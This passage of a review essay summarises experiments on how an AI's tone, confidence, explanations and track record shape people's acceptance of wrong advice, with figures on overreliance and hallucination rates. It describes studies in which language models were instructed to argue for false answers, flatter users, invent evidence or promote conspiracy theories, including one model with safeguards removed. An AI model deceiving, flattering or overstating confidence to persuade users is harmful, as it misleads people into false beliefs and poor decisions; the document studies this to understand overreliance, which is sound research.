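The neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or contextualization alone made it about 7 points less persuasive on the 100-point scale. Adding both made it only 3.6 points less persuasive, which was not a significant difference. It is therefore clear that neither addition made the assistant more persuasive, but the 7-point losses are less certain because they were no longer significant when the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the replies.

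Yazan and colleagues suggest several explanations but did not test them. Praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and analogies to people's hobbies may have weakened the arguments. A neutral assistant that kept mentioning the user's background may also have seemed odd, which would explain why contextualization did less harm when the assistant was warm.

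None of these styles made a detectable difference to people's decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it, so the people who switched to rejecting it were probably responding to the assistant's arguments and not just changing their minds at random. But no group answered twice without talking to the assistant, so the experiment can't show exactly how many people the assistant persuaded.

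Warmth did not detectably change trust either. People rated even the neutral assistant 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the warm version may have had little to add. Today's chatbots are friendly by default, and comparing a friendly one with a very friendly one may reveal little about how friendliness itself affects trust.

The difference between the two experiments could come from the task. A person who can't tell whether a tigress or a mosquito is the right answer has few arguments to weigh, so a friendly tone may sway them. In the flood experiment, people read several specific arguments, and praise could only distract from them. The measures also differ, since the first experiment counted agreement with wrong answers and the second measured confidence in human experts.

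In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to false answers. A polite speaker can be deferential, which invites disagreement, while a warm one may make disagreement feel unkind. This difference could reconcile the result with Yazan and colleagues' first experiment, but no experiment has compared polite and warm chatbots on the same questions.

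### Roles and personas

A developer can also give a chatbot authority by assigning it a role, such as doctor. Degachi and colleagues describe several earlier studies of such roles. In one, people found a chatbot less usable when it presented itself as a nursing student than as a nurse or doctor. In another, younger people bonded more with a distant, expert-like health coach, while older people did better with one that behaved like a peer. In a third, people were less likely to call an agent competent when it referred to the professionals at a local hospital. Degachi and colleagues suggest that these references made the agent look subordinate to the professionals.

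If that is right, a chatbot may lose authority by naming the people or documents behind its advice, because doing so makes clear that the expertise lies elsewhere. Naming them also gives the user a way to check the advice. The result conflicts somewhat with the experiment with Theta, where links to sources made wrong answers less acceptable but led some people to find the replies more credible.

Degachi and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's persona could get people to open sources more often. Fifty-seven people searched for health information with one of two chatbots, which differed in warmth and formality. The researchers concluded that persona is a promising way to influence how often people use source pages, and that its effects on checking and perceived risk depended partly on how well people understood health information. These findings are preliminary because each chatbot had fewer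 than 30 users on average. Warmth and formality also changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

### Whether authority by itself raises trust

The claim that an authoritative tone raises trust depends mainly on Metzger and colleagues' experiment. Genç and colleagues found no such effect, but they had trouble making a chatbot sound submissive, so their result is weak evidence against the claim.

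The two results are compatible if the authoritative chatbot in the first experiment also sounded more certain. Degachi and colleagues call the style in that experiment "assertiveness", which could mean either authority or certainty. Stated certainty raised trust or acceptance in most of the experiments on hedges, and the fundraisers in Genç and colleagues' experiment, who differed little in certainty, earned about the same trust. Two experiments with different tasks can't settle the question, but certainty may account for most of the effect on trust that researchers attribute to authority.

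Authority might also work by making a speaker seem competent. In Su's experiment, the donation experiment and the flood barrier experiment, people who thought the AI was competent were more likely to follow it. In the flood barrier experiment, people who felt emotionally secure with the assistant were less persuaded by it, once the analysis controlled for how competent they thought it was. A manner that changes perceived competence should therefore matter more than one that only makes a chatbot likeable.

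Tone alone did not change perceived competence much. Precise wording had little effect on it in Su's study, and people rated the authoritative fundraisers no more competent than the submissive ones. They did rate the rational fundraisers as more competent than the emotional ones, and the rational ones used more numbers and fewer emotional words. Genç and colleagues had told all eight versions to make up realistic data or stories, so invented statistics may have made the rational ones seem more competent.

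Evidence about overreliance is weaker still. Metzger and colleagues measured trust and attitudes, and Genç and colleagues measured donations, but none of these outcomes can be right or wrong. Calisto's clinicians faced cases with right answers, but the reported gains combine the AI's correct findings with its mistakes. An experiment on authority would need to record separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. It would also need to include the uncertain specialist from the table of examples, who speaks with authority but admits doubt.

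## Following advice that is consistently wrong

People may accept a good deal of wrong advice however an AI presents it. To tell how much of that acceptance is due to an explanation or a confident tone, researchers need to know how much wrong advice people would accept without either. The experiments below were not designed to test tone, but they show how people respond when advice is nearly always wrong, or when it comes from a source they have just seen fail.

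### A robot guide in a simulated fire

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an early case involving a physical robot, in an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues with 42 volunteers, most of them students. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a meeting room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit the volunteer had come in through.

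All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in exploratory tests of different failures. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, which implies that 11 of the 16 in the exploratory tests followed it. Some of them did so even when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

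The robot gave no reasons, so an explanation can't account for this result, but its apparent authority might. The researchers guessed that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, but they did not test this by making it look less official. Only its direction to the dark room was plainly bad advice. In the other cases, following the robot could have been reasonable, because the way back to the marked exit led through the smoke.

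People were less compliant in simulations. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports a virtual evacuation in which 75% of people followed a robot towards an exit. This fell to 60% if the robot had already made a mistake, and to under 12% if people also saw a crowd running the other way. Wagner, who worked on the original experiment, adds that physical tests of these findings have had "mixed results".

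One possible reason for the difference is that people in a simulation are in no danger. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling at risk may make people trust a faulty robot more, perhaps because they want to hand over responsibility. Another possible reason is that the volunteers in the building had no crowd to follow. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored.

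### Fewer "I don't know" answers

Most experiments on AI advice make people choose an answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also let them decline. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that online text rarely mentions, and the model's answers were almost always wrong.

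In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% without AI to 1% with it.

The fourth experiment, with 843 people, also tested whether money made a difference. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The screen reminded them of this at every question. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

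| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without payment, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of "I don't know" answers fell by about 30 points, and the share of right answers fell by about 17. The AI therefore led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right, as well as to questions they would have said they couldn't answer.

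People with AI were also much more confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence from 0 to 100, unpaid participants without AI averaged 30 and got 28% of the questions right. Those with AI averaged 76 and got 10% right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped declining to answer. But participants had little reason to expect the advice to be wrong so often. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and many people would reasonably expect a chatbot to do better than that on a question about a well-known film. The experiments therefore don't rule out that people stopped declining because they thought the AI was accurate.

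But that belief cost people money. Under the payment rule, the average person with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it. A person who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Payment partly offset the harm from the wrong advice. People consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions when they had money at stake and on 5.3 when they did not. They also gave more right answers and declined to answer a little more often, but still far less often than people without AI. In the last experiment, where nobody could avoid seeing the advice, payment doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have overruled the AI more often. Among people without AI, payment made no difference to right answers in the last two experiments, which suggests it worked mainly by making people more sceptical of the advice.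 The researchers did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere.

### Advisors with a good or bad record

Someone who uses an AI repeatedly has more chances to find out that it is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people then stop following its advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

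The advisor was a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. On the first four questions, its answers were always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, they adopted the advisor's answer 95% of the time if it had been right all four times before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had been wrong all four times. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the advisor's record made little difference: the corresponding rates were 90%, 88% and 89%.

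These rates are high partly because participants felt unsure about the last question. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment. The final advice was also right for about half of the participants, so switching was not always an error.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was instead the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and every advisor argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned feedback at random. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct.

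| Wrong advice accepted on the last question | Earlier advice all right | Earlier advice all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record again made no significant difference. The gap between 48% for the unreliable advisor and 38% for the reliable one could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

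Feedback made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an advisor that had always been wrong, but more likely to follow it from one that had been right every time until then. After four confirmed successes, two thirds of people gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. People learned from the feedback how much to rely on the advisor in general, which would usually be useful, but it didn't help them notice that this particular piece of advice was wrong.

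People sometimes followed an advisor they considered unreliable. In the first experiment, they rated the advisor that had always been wrong an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its final answer. They thought its errors were about as likely to be honest mistakes as the result of an instruction to mislead them, although the researchers had explicitly told the model that it could lie.

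Participants received no payment for accuracy, and the results of Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that payment would have made them more careful. All five conversations also took place in one sitting, so the experiments reveal little about trust that builds over months.

### What conversation adds

Across all conditions in the third experiment, people accepted the final wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint. The hint figure gives some idea of how often people accept an AI's answer when it offers no argument. A bad record reduced acceptance in both cases, and the researchers found no clear evidence that it mattered more in conversation.

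The 25-point difference could come from the reasons people were given in conversation, the answers to their objections, the extra time they spent, or the casual, rapport-building style the researchers had told the model to use. Because all of these changed together, the experiment can't show which of them persuaded people.

Conversation did not simply make people accept all advice more often. The first four questions included both right and wrong advice, and the table below covers the cases where participants who received no feedback initially disagreed with the advice. The last two columns use the signal detection formulas given earlier.

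| Form of advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 25% | 32% | −0.21 | 0.57 |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.93 | −0.41 |

People who only saw a hint couldn't tell right advice from wrong. Those who had a conversation were much more willing to change their answer, but also much better at judging when to do so. In most experiments on written justifications, by contrast, reasons raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Being able to ask questions may help people find weak points in an argument. The model also sometimes stopped defending its assigned answer and described it as wrong, almost always when the answer was false.

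This benefit depended on how sure people were to begin with. In an exploratory analysis combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when people were 90% confident in their own answer, the model was 17 points more persuasive if it argued for the truth. At 50% confidence, the advantage was about one point. People probably consult chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, so conversation may give them little protection when they need it most.

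The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisors. The human advisors were participants who, like the model, argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Everyone who received advice got feedback. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. These figures include cases where the advisor supported the answer the person already had. On the first question, when the advisor disagreed with them, 83% of people advised by the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human.

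Differences in what the advisors wrote are a more likely explanation than a preference for machines. Both kinds of advisor were labelled "an advisor" on screen. Participants recognised the AI 94% of the time, but about half of those with a human advisor also thought it was an AI, and these participants were no more or less likely to be persuaded than those who thought it was a person. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' and used far more mathematics. Even when arguing for a right answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

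Human advisors were also much less convincing when they were wrong. On the last question, they persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI's rates were 78% and 63%. The AI's gap was smaller, but not significantly so. Still, the figures suggest that people have more trouble telling which answers to reject when the advisor argues well.

Jones and colleagues also found that the model persuaded people more often in conversations where it flattered them, and less often where it appealed to authority. The link with appeals to authority disappeared once they controlled for the other tactics in the same conversation. Neither link proves that the tactic had an effect, because the model chose its tactics in response to the person. For example, it was more likely to cite authorities when the person had disagreed with it from the start.

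### Arguments for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating what an AI argues from how it argues. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

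The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version whose safeguards the research organisation FAR.AI had largely removed. The second used the standard version, as did the third, but in the third the researchers instructed the model to make only accurate and truthful arguments. They used an automated check against the web to estimate how many of the model's claims were false.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
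|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. Compared with people who heard the case against a theory, those who heard the case for it rated the arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more. Instructing the model to be accurate then cut the increase in belief by roughly 60% and hardly changed its ability to refute a theory.

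The researchers had told the model to argue as a confident expert, and they kept that instruction when they added the one about accuracy, so the drop probably came from the content of the arguments rather than their tone. Tone could still have contributed if restricting the model to facts also made it write more cautiously, which the researchers did not measure. They also recruited participants separately for each experiment, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second.

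The model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to do so truthfully, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to these cases. But their figures imply that belief rose by about 8 points when the model did comply, compared with 11.9 for the standard model, so weaker arguments seem to account for slightly more than half of the improvement.

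Belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. This shows the limits of checking facts one by one, because a model can pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them.

Immediate correction worked well. After the AI argued for a theory, participants read that it might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Like the feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments, this correction was immediate and came from a source that participants had reason to believe, but chatbot users rarely get feedback with either advantage.

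The fourth experiment compared four newer models with their normal safeguards. The researchers asked each model to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Arguments against a theory had a large effect on the social media posts that participants said they would share, while arguments in favour had little effect.

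### Separating tone and reasons from everything else

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to hear the same wrong advice in different tones, so they can't rule out an effect of tone. The robot always looked official, and the conspiracy arguments always came from a model told to sound like an expert, which could have influenced everyone in those experiments.

The hints in Jones and colleagues' third experiment provide the best baseline estimate. Without feedback, people who were almost sure of an answer gave it up 16% to 19% of the time because of a single line with no reason attached. With a conversation, they did so 38% to 48% of the time. So on these questions, roughly two fifths of the acceptance of wrong advice occurred without any argument, rapport or fluent prose. The proportion would probably differ for questions people know less about.

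Tone affects even that baseline, because the hint stated flatly that an answer was correct. In Zhou and colleagues' capital-city quiz, people relied on plain statements about as often as on ones that expressed certainty. A hint that began with "I'm not sure, but" might have persuaded fewer people.

The same doubt applies to the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had access to AI with people who did not, so their result combines the effect of having any answer with the effect of its wording. They suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, but a clumsy one might do the same. To find out, researchers could give everyone the same wrong answers about films and vary only how confident the AI sounds. If hedged answers brought back many of the missing "I don't know" responses, much of the effect would come from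 wording. Otherwise, the mere presence of an answer would be the more likely cause.

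## When more acceptance helps and when it harms

In many of these experiments, explanations or confident wording led people to accept more of an AI's advice, including more of its wrong advice. It is tempting to conclude that they mislead people. If that means they leave people worse off on the whole, the argument needs three premises:

1. Explanations and confident wording make people accept more wrong advice.
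2. The harm from this outweighs the benefit of any extra right advice that people accept.
3. People outside the laboratory respond in much the same way.

The experiments so far mainly concern how much wrong advice people accept. Whether accepting more advice does more harm than good depends on how often the AI is right and how serious its mistakes are.

### How accurate the AI has to be

The experiment with Theta provides figures for a rough calculation. When replies had no sources, Kim and colleagues found that an explanation raised agreement by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability *p*, an explanation therefore changes people's accuracy on these two-choice questions, in percentage points, by

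11.0*p* − 4.6(1 − *p*)

which is positive if

*p* > 4.6 / (11.0 + 4.6) ≈ 0.29

Theta was right half the time, so the gain was 3.2 points. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same shifts would add about 9 points. So people given an explanation can accept more wrong answers and still end up with more right answers overall.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. But someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to combine may lose far more by believing a wrong answer than they would gain by believing a right one. If accepting a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as accepting a right one gains, explanations help only if

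*p* > 4.6*k* / (11.0 + 4.6*k*)

For *k* = 10, the threshold is about 0.81, and for *k* = 100 it is about 0.98.

These thresholds are uncertain because the 4.6-point rise has a standard error of about 3 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 11 points. At 11 points, the threshold would be 0.50 with equal costs and 0.91 with a tenfold cost. The threshold also differs between experiments, and within the experiment with Theta, where explanations had a different effect on replies with sources than on replies without them. The table below shows the same calculation for five comparisons between advice with and without a written justification.

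| Comparison | Rise for right advice | Rise for wrong advice | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, tenfold cost | How often the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues, supporting explanation | 13.6 points | 3.8 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Kim and colleagues, replies without sources | 11.0 | 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Kim and colleagues, replies with sources | 6.5 | 8.7 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 50% |
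| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 4.8 | 6.5 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 83% |
| Chen and colleagues, written reason | 3 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 80% |

If accepting wrong advice is as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the AI was accurate enough for explanations to help in four of the five comparisons. If it is ten times as harmful, the AI was not accurate enough in any of them. Some of the differences used to calculate these accuracy thresholds could easily be due to chance, so the exact thresholds matter less than how much they change with the harm of a mistake.

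Similarly, the earlier calculation for hedges implies that the AI must be right more than about 74% of the time for plain replies to lead to better answers than replies with a random first-person hedge.

### Overstated confidence that improved decisions

People who tend to reject good advice have the most to gain from accepting more of it. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested whether overstating an AI's confidence could help people.

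Participants answered 32 two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income. They moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and their confidence. The AI's answer and confidence then appeared on the same scale, and participants could move the pointer again. Being more confident earned them more if they were right and less if they were wrong.

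The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 64% to 73% for people working alone. Its confidence was roughly calibrated. Yet in the first round of the study, people moved the pointer after seeing the advice in only about half of cases.

The researchers used data from that round to model how people respond to advice, then looked for the stated confidence that would lead to the best final answers. The resulting formula overstated the AI's confidence, mostly by raising the minimum stated confidence so that the AI never seemed close to undecided. The formula did not change which answer the AI recommended.

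Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new people for each task and randomly showed them either the original confidence or the overstated version. On nearly all the tasks, advice improved people's accuracy more when its confidence was overstated. When the researchers repeated the painting and city tasks in Britain, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with overstated confidence. In the American and British data combined, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

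Overstating confidence improved people's accuracy more on tasks where the advice was more accurate, as the break-even calculation would predict. In the researchers' simulations, the gain was 0.7 points when the advice was right 75% of the time and 3.1 points when it was right 85% of the time.

The advice was more accurate than the average participant on every task, so people usually gained by following it more often. A specialist who knew more than the AI might have done worse by doing the same, but the study included no experts. Participants also never learned which answers were right. With feedback, they might have learned to discount the AI's confidence, much as the mock jurors described earlier stopped believing a confident witness who made an error. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and say the method is not suitable for practical use.

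### Averages over many experiments

A single experiment's result may reflect an unusual task or an unusually good AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

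People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI at a task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to follow the AI.

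Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly changed performance, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. This is evidence against the claim that explanations generally make decisions worse. But gains when the AI was right may have cancelled out losses when it was wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The balance depends on the AI's error rate, which the experimenters often chose.

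A later analysis found more favourable results for explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

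The change may have happened because a language model's explanation often contains facts or steps that people can use, while a classifier's highlighting usually adds little to the original material. But the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have used better models or more suitable tasks. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

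### What the laboratory leaves out

In the experiment with Theta, the AI was right 50% of the time, a design choice that can affect the results. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that current models are much more accurate. They chose 50% so that they could compare reactions to right and wrong answers equally well. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, each participant would have to read about 80 replies to see four wrong ones.

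A drawback of making the AI wrong half the time is that its mistakes affect overall accuracy far more than they would in ordinary use. In the experiment on medical questions, which used this error rate, people who saw unhedged replies were about 10 points less accurate than people without AI. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have been about 6 points more accurate than people without AI. The two groups would have been equally accurate if the AI had been right about 75% of the time.

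Researchers can avoid part of this problem by reporting results for right and wrong advice separately. But those results may not hold for a more accurate AI, because its users may catch a smaller share of its mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with feedback, people accepted wrong advice more readily from an advisor that had been right every time before.

The choice of questions also matters. Kim and colleagues took their hard questions from two National Geographic Kids books of surprising facts. People accepted 78.2% of Theta's wrong answers even without an explanation, so an explanation could raise acceptance by at most 21.8 percentage points, and it achieved about a fifth of that. For right answers, it could raise acceptance by at most 32.8 points, and it achieved about a third of that.

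Suppose that on easier questions, people accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without an explanation, and that explanations have the same proportional effect as on hard trivia. Explanations would raise acceptance by about 3 points for right answers and 13 for wrong ones, and the break-even accuracy would be about 0.79 instead of 0.29. In practice, people who know more about a subject might also spot more of the wrong explanations. The threshold from hard trivia is therefore a poor guide to questions people know something about.

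Participants were American adults who had completed at least 100 tasks on Prolific, a website for paid research. Each received $3.75 for about 15 minutes' work, regardless of their answers. In both the maze experiments and the one on film details, people relied less on wrong advice when accuracy affected their pay, so flat payment may exaggerate overreliance. However, many people ask chatbots questions with even less at stake. In Vaccaro and colleagues' later analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

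In Kim and colleagues' earlier study with ChatGPT, participants talked through their thinking and opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with about 26% in the online experiment. Some of this difference may come from being observed, and we can't tell from either figure how often people open sources when they are alone and care about the answer.

Each participant saw only eight of Theta's replies and could not ask it anything. Over months of use, people might learn which subjects a chatbot handles badly, or stop checking after a long run of good answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that people who regularly leave their thinking to AI may lose the skills they need to notice its errors. They consider this more serious than calculators making people slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are far more reliable and replace a much narrower skill. A calculation about single decisions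 leaves out this kind of harm.

Trust scales can also hide effects, especially when they have only one question, such as whether someone would trust a system with similar judgments. Researchers can't tell from one answer whether a person believes the system is competent or believes it means well. Single answers are also noisy. If half of the variation in people's answers were noise, a true effect of 0.30 standard deviations would appear as about 0.21, and researchers would need twice as many participants to detect it.

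### Scrutiny in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how people reply to chatbots outside experiments. They used two collections of conversations, most of them with ChatGPT, that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. From these they took 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, and had a language model classify the messages. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

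Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of those cases, by asking for support or confirmation or by disputing it. In the other 71.3%, they continued without visibly questioning it, but some may have checked it elsewhere or doubted it privately, so this figure does not measure trust. The study also left out answers that received no reply and did not record whether the answers were right, so it cannot show how often people accept a chatbot's errors.

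The wording of an answer was only weakly related to what users did next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support rather than carry on, and 4% more likely to dispute the answer rather than carry on. Both differences are small, but in the direction the experiments on hedges would suggest. Features of the answer predicted the user's reaction with a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, at 0.59.

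Users were also more likely to question answers that referred to research, experts or another authority. If such references simply made people defer to the chatbot, one would expect users to question these answers less. But chatbots may refer to authorities more often on disputed subjects, where users would have more questions anyway. Because nobody assigned the wording at random, these results can't show what effect it had.

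Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned about 71% of the answers or more. These conversations were more common in technical help than in writing tasks. Users were similarly split in the experiment with Theta, where most people never opened a source but 45 opened at least one every time they could. An average effect may therefore describe few individual users well.

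The conversations also contained few links of the kind that had helped people reject Theta's wrong answers. Biswas and Lin detected references to an authority in 31.9% of answers, but web addresses in only 1.3%. The first figure may be nearer 21%, because a check suggested about a third of the detected references were false alarms. The second may be too low, because some links were missing from the records. The conversations date from 2025 or earlier, and newer chatbots may link to sources more often.

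Reports of harm show that people sometimes rely too much on AI outside experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models examine 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and counted a case as overreliance only if all three agreed. The number of such cases increased as AI became more common. In one well-known example, lawyers filed a document citing six court cases that a language model had invented. But people rarely report when good advice helped them, so incident reports can't show whether users are worse off overall.

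### How often models answer without knowing

A remaining question is how accurate real chatbots are when people need their help. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess on difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

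Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. This does not mean that more than half of their answers are wrong. If a model answers a share *a* of all questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of *h*, then

share of its answers that are right = *a* / [*a* + *h*(1 − *a*)]

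Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September, answered 67% of the questions correctly. Its overall score, roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 43. It therefore answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly and declined about 9%, so about 74% of the answers it gave were right.

Based on the figures from the experiment with Theta, explanations would make people more accurate at that level, which would help overall if all mistakes were equally bad. But explanations would do more harm than good if accepting wrong advice did ten times as much harm as accepting right advice did good. Everyday questions are probably easier than those on the test, which is meant to be hard. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between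 models.

A model can also become more reliable by declining more often, even if it can't answer any more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the revised set of questions, so it isn't evidence of an increase. For a hypothetical model that can correctly answer 60% of the questions, a fall from 92% to 51% would raise the share of its answers that are correct from 62% to 75%. A further fall in the hallucination rate to 10% would raise that share to 94%, above the tenfold-cost thresholds for Theta's explanations both with and without sources.

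A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful, though. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the September leaderboard, at 1%, probably because it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. People would also have to accept "I don't know" from a chatbot and look elsewhere, instead of switching to one that always has an answer. The experiment didn't test whether they would, because Theta never declined a question.
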